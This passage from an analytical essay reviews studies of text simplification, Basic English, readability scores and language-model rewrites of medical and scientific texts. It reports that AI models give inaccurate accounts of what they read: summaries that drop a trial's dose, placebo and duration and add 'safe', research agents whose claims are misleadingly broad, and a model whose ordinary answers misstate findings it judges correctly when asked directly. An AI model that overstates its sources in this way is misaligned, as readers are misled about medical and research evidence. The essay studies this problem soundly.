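We cannot tell from the aircraft trials whether the approved dictionary or the writing rules reduced the errors, because the Simplified English documents followed both. The airline study gives weak evidence for the rules, because Simplified English helped only on the two difficult cards, where the grammar rules required many changes. The original versions of those cards had 17 and 19 words per sentence, and at least a quarter of their language was passive. The easy cards had 8 and 13 words per sentence and few passives, so they already came close to following the rules. However, the difficult cards may also have contained more unapproved words, and Boeing's writers could have improved other things while revising them.

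Studies of language learners suggest that simpler words help comprehension more than simpler sentences do. In Blau's 1982 study, readers tended to do worse with short, simple sentences than with complex ones. Crossley and colleagues report that in a 1998 study by Tweissi, simplifying only the words improved comprehension more than simplifying both the words and the sentences. They add that he did not check how else the versions differed. The weaker Navy recruits showed the same pattern when they answered from memory.

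The kind of text may explain part of the disagreement. A maintenance procedure is a series of separate actions, so a writer can give each one its own short sentence and lose very little. Stories and explanations depend more on the links between sentences. An AI agent's report can contain both a list of completed steps and an explanation of why it skipped one, and a strict limit on sentence length should do less harm to the list.

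## Tests of texts simplified by language models

Duffy and U'Ren rewrote eight Navy passages by hand. A language model can rewrite a passage in seconds, so researchers can now test simplified texts on more topics and with many more readers. In an unusually large trial run by Google, 4,563 people answered nearly 50,000 questions about 31 texts. *Making complex text understandable* (Ardila and Kakarmath, 2025) describes the trial and the system that produced the simplified texts.

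### How Google's system rewrote a text

Google wanted to make texts easier without adding or removing information. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast version of Google's language model, rewrote the texts by following a written instruction, or prompt. Gemini models also graded each rewrite for readability and fidelity. The readability grade ran from 1 to 10. Google adjusted the grading prompt to match human judgements, and found that the resulting grades agreed with people's better than the Flesch–Kincaid grade did. For fidelity, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model, looked for each of the original's claims in the rewrite and noted anything lost, added or distorted. Serious errors counted for more.

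Gemini 1.5 Pro then used the grades and errors to revise the prompt for the rewriting. Google repeated this cycle 824 times, until the grades stopped improving.

Bruce and colleagues had warned against writing to a readability score, and Google's system did this hundreds of times. But the system also graded rewrites for fidelity to the original, which should have penalised any that dropped the link between a tree's new bark and its healing. Google then tested the finished texts on people, a step that publishers who relied on a formula could skip.

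### What Google's readers understood

The texts came from six subjects: biomedical research, biology, law, finance, literature and philosophy, and aerospace and computer science. For each subject, Google turned away people who said they had expertise in it and randomly divided the rest into six groups. Two groups read the originals, two read the simplified versions and two had both. Within each pair, one group could look at the text while answering and the other could not. For each text, people who had seen only the original wrote two multiple-choice questions with five possible answers each.

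Readers of the originals answered 44.3 percent of the questions correctly, and readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2 percent. This difference of 3.9 points is close to the 3.3 points that Navy recruits gained from simpler words when they had seen the questions first.

Accuracy fell by up to nine points when readers could not look back at the text, but the benefit of simplification stayed at about four points. The Navy experiments found a worthwhile benefit only for weaker readers who answered from memory. Google's overall figures do not contradict that result, because they combine weak and strong readers. But they suggest that simplification can help people who have the text in front of them.

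Readers of the simplified texts were also more confident in their answers, by 0.24 points on a scale from −2 to 2, and found the task easier, by 0.33 points on a similar scale.

The gains differed greatly between subjects. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the range in which the true gain probably lies. It assumes that the six groups were equal in size, that the gains are for readers who could see the text, and that the answers were independent of each other.

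| Subject | Texts | Questions | Gain in points | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research | 5 | 10 | 14.6 | 10.8 to 18.4 |
| Finance | 7 | 14 | 5.5 | 2.2 to 8.8 |
| Aerospace and computer science | 4 | 8 | 3.8 | −0.4 to 8.0 |
| Law | 5 | 10 | 3.5 | −0.3 to 7.3 |
| All six subjects | 31 | 62 | 3.9 | 2.4 to 5.4 |

The intervals for biomedical research and finance exclude zero, so those gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The other two gains are borderline. Ardila and Kakarmath call all four significant, and they could be right, because comparing the two versions question by question would narrow the intervals a little. But one person's answers tend to resemble each other, and accounting for that would widen the intervals.

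Google's headline figures leave out two subjects, biology and literature/philosophy. For the overall gain to be only 3.9 points, readers in those subjects must have scored about two points lower on average with the simplified texts. A difference that small could easily be chance, but simplification had no visible benefit there. One of the biology texts, a passage from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, uses mostly familiar words but is hard because of its long sentences and careful argument.

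### Why the biomedical texts improved most

The biggest improvement on a single question was 38 points. The question was about what happens to a patient's lungs in a disease that combines emphysema and fibrosis. The correct answer was that lung tissue is destroyed and scarring develops. The original passage had "diffuse interstitial fibrosis", which doesn't help readers who don't know that fibrosis is scarring. The simplified version had "widespread scarring of the lung tissue, called fibrosis".

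Here the question depended on an important word that the reader did not know. Even Duffy and U'Ren thought simpler words could help in such cases. Readers of the rewrite could also match the word *scarring* in the text with the same word in the answer. The questions in the aircraft work-card trial had avoided this problem.

The same rewrite wrongly said that the disease was becoming more common. The original called it "increasingly recognized", which means that doctors identify it more often. Neither question covered this, so the error did not affect anyone's score.

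### How far the Google result extends

A trial with thousands of readers can still have too few texts. The intervals in the table show how much the results might change with different readers, but not with different texts, and the biomedical result comes from only five. Results on three of its ten questions improved by 38, 28 and 28 points, so those on the other seven must have improved by about seven points on average. Five different articles might have produced a much smaller gain, or a larger one. Google's own analysis may not have allowed for this variation, in which case it makes the results look more certain than they are.

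Two questions per text is also very few. A rewrite could damage most of a passage without lowering anyone's score if the two sentences that answered the questions stayed clear.

Google excluded people with expertise from the trial, so the results cover only readers who were new to the subject. In earlier studies, people who already knew a lot about a topic gained little from an easier text. A programmer checking an AI agent's report on a software change would be more like the people Google excluded.

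Google recruited its participants through a survey platform, and they had no particular reason to care about emphysema. The researchers thought that some had hurried through the questions for the money, which would lower the overall scores. If Klare was right that highly motivated readers can cope with a hard text, the gain from simplifying it might be smaller among people who needed the information.

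### Letters and scan reports

Several studies have tested whether a language model can make patients' medical documents clearer. *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026) used three German hospital letters about high blood pressure, diabetes and diabetic kidney disease. Doctors listed 24 things a patient should learn from each letter to stay safe at home. Forty-eight actors trained to play patients each read both the hospital's letter and a version by OpenAI's GPT-4, in random order. They answered open questions in their own words with the letter still in view.

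Participants fully stated 45.7 percent of the points with the GPT-4 letters, compared with 38.5 percent with the hospital letters. The share they missed entirely fell from 34.8 to 24.3 percent. They wrote their own answers, so unlike Google's readers, they could not get these scores by guessing or matching words.

The largest gain was on medication, where complete answers rose from 50.8 to 66.9 percent. The hospital letters had listed medication changes in a condensed table without further explanation. GPT-4 wrote sentences instead, including one that told the patient that metformin and empagliflozin "help control blood sugar". No small vocabulary would include either drug's name. The new letter kept the names and explained what the drugs were for, which the patient needed to know.

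On diet and other everyday care, the share of complete answers rose only from 39.7 to 42.6 percent, which could be chance. Holderried and colleagues noted that participants still did poorly on this material even though GPT-4 had simplified it fairly successfully. At least half the participants missed certain points, and most of those points required them to connect several facts, such as a symptom and what to do about it. This fits the view that readers need more than easier wording to work out what a text means for them.

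GPT-4 left out five of the 72 points. The researchers excluded these from the main comparison. This exclusion favours the GPT-4 letters, because patients cannot learn what a letter leaves out. The researchers then repeated the analysis with all 72 points and found the same overall pattern. Their statistical method also allowed for some points being harder than others and some participants being better readers. But the study used only three letters, so it has the same problem as Google's test of five biomedical texts.

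*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* reports larger gains in two experiments. Among 341 adults recruited online, the median comprehension score was 4 with a GPT-4 letter and 2 with a conventional one. Among 791 medical and nursing students in Turin, the medians were 4 and 3, so the GPT-4 letter helped even readers with some medical training. The researchers assigned letters by whether a participant's age was odd or even, which is not truly random, though it is hard to see how this could have produced the difference. A bigger concern is that the experiments compared only one letter of each kind, so the GPT-4 letter may have scored higher because the conventional one was poorly written.

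A randomized trial of a brain scan report had a much weaker result. Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, asked ChatGPT to explain one report "in simple terms" and tested 803 people recruited online. Those who read the simplified version scored 5.78 out of 7, and those who read the original scored 5.61. The difference was significant in the researchers' test, which compares the ranks of the scores, but an ordinary 95 percent interval for the difference in averages runs from about −0.02 to 0.36, so there may have been no gain.

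One reason may be that the readers had little room to improve. More than 80 percent had a university degree, and those who read the original got about 80 percent of the questions right. The simplified report did not make people less anxious either. Those who understood more tended to be slightly more worried, although the study cannot show that understanding caused the worry.

### Patients who say they understand

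Studies with real patients have mostly relied on the patients' own accounts. In *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025), 200 people with cancer alternately received a standard CT scan report or a version simplified by Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The simplified reports cut the median reading time from seven minutes to two and lowered the average reading grade from 13.7 to 8.9. Patients who read them were far more likely to say they understood the reports.

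These effects are large, but nobody tested what the patients had understood, and the shorter reading time may be partly due to skimming. The patients also knew which kind of report they had, which may have affected their ratings.

*Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies with 12,922 simplified reports. Patients and other lay readers rated how understandable the reports were on a five-point scale, giving the originals an average of 2.16 and the simplified versions 4.04. The review found no comparable body of tests measuring how well readers understood the reports.

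The simplified reports were often longer because the models added definitions and comparisons as well as using easier words. Unlike a writer of Basic English, a model that isn't limited to a word list can keep a technical term and explain it.

In the cancer trial, radiologists reviewed every simplified report and found factual errors in 6 percent, omissions in 7 percent and inappropriate additions in 3 percent. They judged that 4 percent of reports had severe factual errors and 4 percent had severe omissions. Across the studies that Alabed and colleagues combined, 7.2 percent of simplified reports had an error and 0.9 percent had one that mattered clinically, but the second figure comes from only two studies. Most of the studies in the review used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and clinicians rated GPT-4's reports as clearly more accurate. Today's models are several generations newer and may well make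 fewer mistakes.

*Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for two randomized trials in neurosurgery. Patients will receive a medically checked translation into everyday language before they see the doctor. The trials will mainly test whether this improves the conversation between patient and doctor, which is again not a test of comprehension.

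### Summaries by models and by people

A simplified text may be better than the original but worse than one a skilled person would write. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, compared plain summaries of 50 medical abstracts. Each abstract had one summary by a person and six by a language model instructed to aim for different qualities, such as simplicity or coherence. The 150 participants, none with medical training, rated the summaries and answered multiple-choice questions that were the same for every version.

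Readers rated the model's summaries about as highly as the human ones, but answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human ones. All six of the model's versions had better readability scores than the human summaries. Someone choosing by those scores would have picked the summaries that readers understood less well, and the readers' ratings would not have revealed the mistake. The summaries that the model wrote when told to write simply received the lowest ratings for simplicity.

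Guo and colleagues doubted that online workers answer carefully, and only 459 of the 1,346 complete responses passed their stricter checks. They used the full set to compare the human and model summaries, so some of those answers probably came from people who were not reading closely. But careless answers would usually hide a difference between the two kinds of summary and are unlikely to create one. The human summaries were also shorter, which may have made the answers easier to find. The study did not compare the model's summaries with the original abstracts, so it does not show that simplification by a model is useless.

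Other research is more favourable to models. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) compared 18 summaries by ChatGPT with 18 by people. (Cochrane is an organisation that reviews medical evidence.) *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work found a model's summaries could match or exceed human ones in readability and informativeness. Again, this is different from testing what readers learned.

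Chan and colleagues tested personalized chatbot summaries with 50 people who had no medical background. Each person first read three expert-written summaries of Cochrane reviews. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot at least three questions and then read a summary it wrote for them based on that conversation. They understood the personalized summaries better than the experts' summaries.

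That is encouraging, because a summary tailored to its reader's questions could give beginners the background they need without boring everyone else. But the study cannot show that the summaries caused the improvement. Participants discussed each topic with the chatbot before they read its summary. Everyone also read the expert summaries first, so practice may have helped. Of the 83 people who completed the first stage, only 50 finished the study. The researchers also found that personalising a summary could introduce false statements or reinforce what the reader already believed.

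Outside medicine, Im and Färber (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, showed summaries of computer science papers to people from other scientific fields. In 73 of 92 comparisons, readers thought the model's simplified version was easier to understand than the original. The readers took no comprehension test, and some noticed that replacing a technical term with a general phrase had made the text less precise.

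### Free simplification and fixed word lists

In all these studies, the model could use any words. A search found no trials that held a model to a fixed word list and then tested readers. The results therefore support using a model to simplify difficult texts, at least for readers new to the subject, but they do not show what would happen if the model were limited to a vocabulary of 850 or 1,000 words.

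Restricting a model to a word list could easily remove some of what helped readers. Google's rewrite kept *emphysema* and *fibrosis* and explained both, so it is partly an example of elaboration, as in the Japanese study by Ross and colleagues. A model restricted to Ogden's 850 words could not use either term, or even *lung*. It might still convey that part of the body was damaged and scarred, and readers might do just as well on the question about scarring, but nobody has tried it.

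Guo and colleagues calculated what share of each summary's words belonged to the 1,000 most common in English, a list about as long as Basic with its science words. The human and model summaries had similar shares, yet readers understood the human ones better. Something other than common words must explain that difference, perhaps length, organisation or the choice of what to include. But because the shares hardly differed, the study could not show how much a large change in vocabulary would matter.

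People who adapt texts for a living do not seem to rely on common words either. *Do professionally adapted texts follow existing Easy-to-Understand (E2U) language guidelines?* (Deleanu, Orăsan and colleagues, 2025) examined 31 texts that professionals had adapted for autistic readers and 100 newspaper articles that teachers' editors had adapted for learners of English. Every guideline the researchers studied recommended familiar words, but the adapted texts had almost the same average word frequency as the standard ones. The adapters kept some rare and technical words, explained others and removed the rest, sometimes doing all three in one text.

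The professionals did make the vocabulary easier in another way. In the newspaper articles, the share of words at the most advanced level for learners fell from 8.4 to 3.7 percent. They apparently removed difficult words where they could and kept the ones the reader needed. A fixed list does not allow this kind of word-by-word judgement. Deleanu and colleagues did not test any readers, so their study describes what experienced writers do but does not establish that it works best.

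Google could check each rewrite against an original that a person had written, but an AI agent's report of what it has just done has no original text to check it against.

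## Where a small vocabulary fails technical content

People who adapt texts for learners keep some technical terms because no easier word means the same thing. *Aggrandizement* is just a hard word, and replacing it with "increasing their power" loses very little. But a technical term stands for a definition that people in a field have agreed on, often along with a way to test whether it applies. The definition separates things that everyday words don't distinguish. For example, physicists use *speed* for how fast something moves and *velocity* for how fast it moves in a particular direction. In his book on Basic for science, Ogden replaced *speed* with "rate of motion", and a translator could easily write the same for *velocity*, losing the distinction.

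### Two terms in Basic English

A *classifier* is a program that sorts things into classes, such as spam and ordinary email, after learning from examples that people have already sorted. It *overfits* when it picks up accidental details of those examples, so that it does well on them and much worse on new ones. An AI agent that was building a spam filter might report, "The classifier overfits." One way to put this in Basic English is:

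"This machine for putting things in groups does well with the examples used in its teaching, but not with new examples."

Ogden's list has *machine*, *thing*, *group*, *example*, *teaching* and *new*, as well as the small words. It also covers *putting* and *does*, which are forms of his verbs *put* and *do*, and *used*, which is *use* with a regular ending. *Program* is missing, and so is *training*, because Ogden lists *train* in the railway sense.

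The paraphrase has 21 words where the original has three, but it works fairly well. A reader who has never heard of overfitting learns what the problem is and can ask a sensible question, such as how many of the new emails the filter got wrong.

The paraphrase is less precise than "overfitting" because it also covers other failures. For example, a filter might fail on new emails because they are in Spanish and all its examples were in English. Engineers would not normally call that overfitting. They would fix it by collecting Spanish examples, whereas they might fix overfitting by making the classifier simpler. Adding "of the same sort" to the end of the paraphrase mostly solves this, and those four words are also on the Basic English list.

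The next example goes worse. Suppose the agent times 100 people using a new tool and finds that they take 50 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes and a standard error of 2 minutes. The *standard deviation* measures how far individual people's times typically are from the average. The *standard error* measures how far the average for a group of this size typically is from the average for everyone who might use the tool. One follows from the other:

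standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of people) = 20 ÷ √100 = 2 minutes

*Error* is on Ogden's list, but *standard*, *deviation* and *average* are not. For a *standard* solution in chemistry, Ogden suggested "reference or normal", so a writer might describe the standard deviation as "how far off the numbers normally are". This phrase uses only allowed words and, at seven words, is within Ogden's limit of nine, but it describes the standard error just as well.

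A reader who sees only this phrase can't tell whether the number is a standard deviation or a standard error. Someone who has an hour free and wants to know whether she will finish needs the standard deviation. If the times follow the usual bell-shaped curve, about three people in ten take longer than 60 minutes. But if she reads that the numbers are normally off by 2 minutes, she will conclude that almost everyone finishes within the hour. Someone comparing the tool with a rival that took 55 minutes on average needs the standard error to judge whether chance could explain the difference.

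The reader also loses a way to check the report. If it uses both terms, she can divide the standard deviation, 20, by the square root of 100, the number of people tested, and confirm that the result matches the standard error. She also knows that testing 400 people should cut the standard error to about 1 minute and leave the standard deviation near 20. If the report describes both numbers the same way, she can't tell when the agent has mixed them up.

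A careful writer could keep the two apart in Basic. The standard error might become "how far the middle for this group normally is from the middle for all persons". But that takes 15 words, and by Ogden's rule a paraphrase that long is a reason to keep the term. It is also slightly wrong, because the middle time has half the people on either side of it, and if a few people took three hours, the average would be well above it. To describe an average exactly, the writer would have to explain the addition and division, using two words that are both on Basic's list.

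### The cost in length

A report on an experiment may use the same term many times. Suppose a one-word term appears 12 times and the writer replaces it each time with a nine-word phrase, the longest that Ogden's rule allows:

12 × 9 = 108 words

If the writer defines the term once in nine words and then uses it, the total is much smaller:

9 + 12 × 1 = 21 words

When a technical term would appear only once, a nine-word paraphrase is one word shorter than the term plus a nine-word definition. From the second use onwards, defining the term is shorter, starting at 11 words against 18. Over twelve uses, a two-word term such as *standard error* would take 33 words including its definition, against 108 for the paraphrase. Defining the term also lets readers who already know it skip the explanation, which they can't do when a paraphrase recurs throughout the text.

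Most writers would not repeat all nine words 12 times, but would write the full phrase once and then shorten it to something like "this error". That in effect invents a technical term without telling the reader that it has a fixed meaning. The reader also can't look it up, because nobody else uses "this error" in that sense.

Claude Shannon's remark about the high redundancy of Basic English fits this arithmetic. By the fifth or sixth time, a reader who sees the first few words of the phrase can predict the rest, so most of the 108 words add nothing. Shannon put the redundancy of ordinary English at about 50 percent, using this formula:

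redundancy = 1 − (actual entropy ÷ maximum entropy)

Entropy is the average unpredictability of a text, and it is highest when every word is equally likely. Shannon gave no figure for Basic. *An evaluation of Shannon's "Basic English" redundancy conjecture*, a research proposal, states that its author knew of no attempt to test the remark. It proposes comparing texts such as the Bible and stories by Poe with their Basic translations. Since Basic often replaces one word with a phrase, the project would measure the predictability of word sequences as well as single words.

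Redundancy can be useful. Extra words that turned a fragment into a sentence helped pilots understand spoken warnings. But repeating a definition 12 times only helps a reader who has forgotten it, and that reader could look back.

### Ogden's allowance for science

Ogden knew that 850 words were too few for science. He added lists that brought the total to 1,000, and he also accepted any technical word that was already international. He pointed out that entomologists had more than 10,000 names for ants alone, which he did not intend to paraphrase. He thought scientists mainly needed a simple language to put between their technical words.

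Ogden chose the science words by how often they occurred, how hard they were to define and how useful they were for defining other words. This is more sensible than his method for the main list, which gave little weight to frequency. His committee at first expected scientists to need only the general vocabulary and technical terms. They changed their minds after translating real papers, and added words such as *investigation* and *explanation*. They also added *length* and *strength*, after considerable opposition on theoretical grounds.

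The book on Basic for science gives examples of how a translator can change a term's meaning by replacing it with easy words. *Steam* cannot become "water gas", because chemists already use that name for a mixture of gases that they make by passing steam over coal. *Final state* cannot become "end condition", which had a different technical meaning. *Uniform motion* cannot become "regular motion", which suggests motion that repeats, like that of a pendulum.

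These mistakes are hard for a beginner to spot because the words look ordinary. A beginner who reads "water gas" will probably form a clear picture of the wrong thing, whereas with an unfamiliar term she would at least know that she didn't understand it.

Sometimes even the literal meaning of a term is misleading. Chemists understood *ashless* filter paper to be almost ashless. Changing the term to "mineral-free" would have overstated the paper's purity, because chemists had no convention of reading *mineral-free* as *almost mineral-free*. Ogden therefore kept *ashless* and explained it in a footnote. In a paper on aerodynamics, he wrote "one plane moving in parallel direction over another" and put *shearing* in brackets after it. Basic also let writers put a technical term in quotation marks and explain it using words from the list.

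Ogden had the scientists who wrote the three sample papers check the Basic versions, and they approved them with only small corrections. This is decent evidence that a skilled translator could preserve the content. But the scientists already understood their own papers, so their approval does not show that anyone else found the translations easier.

Once writers can use any term they explain, a text in Basic starts to look like a normal text with good definitions. The small vocabulary may still help with writing those definitions. A textbook might define the standard error as "the standard deviation of the sampling distribution of the mean", which is correct but nearly useless to a beginner. Limiting definitions to common words prevents definitions like this. Ogden's colleagues did this on a large scale. According to *The Basic Words*, their *General Basic English Dictionary* explains 20,000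 English words in Basic.

A short word list would be useful for defining technical terms, but the rest of the text would not have to follow it. A good definition may not need the list either. The explanation of *fibrosis* from Google's model did not use the list, but it used words that readers already knew.

### Whether defining a term is enough

*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (Hillary Shulman, Graham Dixon, Olivia Bullock and Daniel Colón Amill, 2020) reports that jargon made short passages feel harder and left readers less interested in science, even when definitions were available. The study's 650 adults read about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting, either in versions full of jargon or in everyday words. Some of those who read the jargon could see a term's definition by moving the mouse over it.

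This counts against just attaching a glossary to a technical explanation. But the experiment mainly measured how people felt, and readers may learn more from a passage they find unpleasant, or miss a distinction in an everyday version they enjoy. A definition that appears only when someone points at a word also interrupts reading more than a few explanatory words in the sentence would.

This result and the patient letters, which explained drug names instead of removing them, suggest defining only the terms that readers need. If readers will see a term only once, as is often true in a news story, an everyday phrase is probably better. But someone who supervises an AI agent every day will see the same terms constantly, so learning 20 of them might save her a lot of reading.

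### Claims that lose their limits

A simplified text can keep every technical term and still misstate what a study found. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for summaries that made a result sound broader than the original did, for example by turning a statement about the patients in a trial into one about patients in general.

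One trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, without affecting their body mass index. Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote in its summary that the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option for improving glycaemic control" in such patients. The summary kept the hardest word, *glycaemic*, but dropped the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks. It also added *safe*, which was not in the original conclusion.

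Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had at least one broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many summaries had one, first when the researchers simply asked for a summary and then when they told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

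Asking for accuracy made the results worse for three of these four models. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries of full medical articles than in experts' summaries of the same articles.

Peters and Chin-Yee's measure is rather strict: it counts a change from "did not result in" to "does not significantly increase" as a broader claim, though many readers would hardly notice the difference. But readers do notice some of these changes. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Some conclusions were flat statements, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", and others were in the past tense or had a hedge such as *might*. Laypeople thought the flat statements applied more widely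 and were more credible than most of the scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave them even higher ratings.

A scientist may therefore write a short general sentence and expect readers to supply the usual caveats, but a lay reader may take the sentence almost literally. Easier words would not prevent this, because the caveats would still be missing.

Newer models still overstate what they have read. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search for documents and write long reports. It used AI models to collect evidence for and against each main claim and to score how far the claim went beyond that evidence. On every set of questions, at least 22 percent of each system's claims were misleadingly strong or broad. For Gemini Deep Research, the figure was between 85 and 93 percent. An AI judge's scores are less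 reliable than an expert's, but scoring errors alone are unlikely to explain differences this large.

A model's report may not reflect what the model can correctly identify. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models whether 40 research questions from newly accepted papers were still open. When it had to answer yes or no, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly identified 98 percent of them as unstudied, but its ordinary answers stated this plainly for only 8 percent. Across the systems Zyskind checked, 34 of 43 claims that an earlier paper had nearly answered a question were wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

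Zyskind then built the answers from these separate judgments and checks, and Astra's share of plain statements rose from 8 to 95 percent. This method seems more promising than a general instruction to be accurate. A developer could have a model write its simplified explanation and then check, one claim at a time, whether the explanation still includes each limit in its notes.

None of these studies restricted vocabulary, so they are not evidence that a word list makes claims too broad. Ogden's list includes *some*, *may*, *almost*, *only* and *if*, which are enough to limit most claims. But using Basic can still lead to overly broad claims indirectly, because the text is already long and a writer trying to shorten it may find the conditions easiest to cut.

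### Hard ideas and bad writing

Supporters of plain language can reply that much technical prose is hard because people write it badly. The best evidence comes from contracts. In *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson (2022) analysed about 10 million words of English and found that contracts had far more passives, rare words and clauses in the middle of other clauses than nine other kinds of writing and speech.

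In two experiments with 184 people, readers remembered and understood contract passages with these features less well than versions without them. Clauses in the middle of other clauses hurt memory the most. Experienced readers had trouble too, which suggests that a lack of legal knowledge was not the main problem.

The three researchers tested lawyers next, in *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023). The lawyers also remembered and understood more of the simplified contracts, and rated them just as enforceable as the originals. So the difficult style added little legal precision, at least in the lawyers' opinion.

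These results strongly support rewriting contracts, but they give much weaker support for a fixed word list, because the worst feature was grammatical. A vocabulary limit would not rule out a sentence like "The box that the man that you saw took was full", which uses only Basic words but which most people will have to read twice.

The researchers could also replace many rare legal words with common ones that meant the same thing. Scientific prose has plenty of rare words that can be replaced this way, and Ogden was good at finding them. He suggested *like* for *analogous* and *forking* for *bifurcation*, and he thought "presents fundamental difficulties" should be "makes it hard". An editor could make all these changes without a word list. But no common word means the same thing as *standard error*.

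Computer scientists made this distinction, though not always consistently, when they edited the model's simplified summaries in Im and Färber's study. In one published example, the model had changed "computational lexicon" to "computer-based dictionary" and "syntactic information" to "grammar information", and the editor restored both terms. The editor also changed *about* back to *approximately*, which makes the sentence harder without adding anything.

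The model also changed "arbitrary threshold" to "chosen limit". "Arbitrary" implies that a different cut-off might have been just as good, while "chosen" could suggest that somebody had a reason for this one. Both phrases are easy enough that counting hard words would not reveal the problem, so an editor needs to understand the subject.

### When a better score means better understanding

A readability score is most likely to reflect how well readers understand a text when the difficulty comes from long sentences and rare words that have common equivalents. Shortening the sentences and replacing those words in a contract improves the score and helps readers. The biomedical texts in the Google trial seem to have been hard for the same reasons, although the rewrite also explained terms it kept.

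Readability scores are much less useful when the hard part of a text is understanding a distinction. In the timing example, the standard deviation was 20 minutes. The table gives the Flesch–Kincaid grade for three ways of reporting it.

| Sentence | Accurate? | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The standard deviation was twenty minutes. | Yes | 10.4 |
| The standard error was twenty minutes. | No | 6.4 |
| The numbers were normally off by twenty minutes. | Ambiguous | 6.7 |

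The false sentence gets the lowest reading grade, making it look easiest, and scores four grades below the true one because *error* has two fewer syllables than *deviation*. Grades for single sentences are unreliable, but a shorter wrong term would also lower the grade of a longer text.

Dropping the limits on a claim has a similar effect. Llama cut the dulaglutide trial's conclusion from 43 words to 18. The shorter sentence alone lowers the reading grade by 0.39 × 25, or nearly ten grades.

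A text can also become more useful while its score gets worse. Im and Färber report that the model's summaries had an average grade of 12.1 and the experts' edited versions 13.0, partly because the experts had restored technical terms. Nobody tested readers on the edited versions, so it is unknown whether they were easier to learn from. In the Japanese study, added explanations raised the grade without making the text harder to understand.

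An automatic check of a summary against its source may not correct for this. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports that 40.6 percent of the content in plain-language summaries by human experts had no support in the source, compared with 9.6 percent in scientific summaries by a model. The comparison is rough because the summaries came from different collections. The researchers suspected that much of the unsupported content was background the experts had added for lay readers. Tuning a model on both measures could therefore train it to leave out definitions, since they make sentences longer and are usually not in the source.

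## Whether fewer words or concepts make an AI system easier to predict

Limiting an AI system's prose to a short word list changes how the system describes its work, but not how it does the work. Some systems, however, make their predictions using a fixed list of named concepts. The best-known kind is the concept bottleneck model, which scores an input on each concept and then predicts from those scores. Researchers have tested whether short concept lists help people predict what a model will do, which is one sign that they understand the model.

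### From X-ray to concepts to grade

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, describes a model with two parts. The first takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives each concept a score between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the concept is present. The second calculates the prediction from these scores alone.

Imagine a program that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4 and has only two concepts. Suppose it has learned this rule:

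grade = 2 × bone spurs + 2 × narrow joint space

For one X-ray, it scores bone spurs at 0.9 and narrow joint space at 0.2:

2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.2

The program rounds this to grade 2. A doctor who sees that the joint space is clearly narrow can change the 0.2 to 1, which raises the result to 3.8, or grade 4. Researchers call this kind of correction an *intervention*.

The concept list works like a controlled vocabulary. Somebody chooses it in advance, and the program can explain a grade only in those terms. A doctor has to learn each concept only once, and can then compare any two X-rays or notice that a patient's score for narrow joint space has gone up since last year. In free prose, "some narrowing" in one report and "reduced space" in the next may or may not mean the same thing.

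Unlike a word list for prose, the design ensures that the grade depends only on the scores. The explanation can still be unfaithful, because the scores often contain more information than their names describe.

### Answering faster

A shorter explanation might help people answer questions about a model faster, predict its output more accurately, or understand why it produced that output. An explanation can do one of these without doing the others.

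Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied what slows readers down in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Participants read sets of if-then rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew. The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept 367, excluding most of the others because they failed the practice questions.

New terms slowed people down the most. Each additional term the rules defined added about six seconds, so going from one to five added more than 20. Making the rules longer added around 10 seconds, and repeating the same terms added a few seconds at most. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, but the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, so a harder explanation would mostly have made them slower rather than less accurate.

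People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a condition in full each time than when the rules gave it a name and then used the name. Participants got almost no use out of the names they learned, because each name appeared only twice in the rules and each question was about a different alien. The result therefore seems to count against defining a term that readers will use only briefly, but a fixed list could still help regular readers, who would keep using the terms they had learned.

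### Predicting the output

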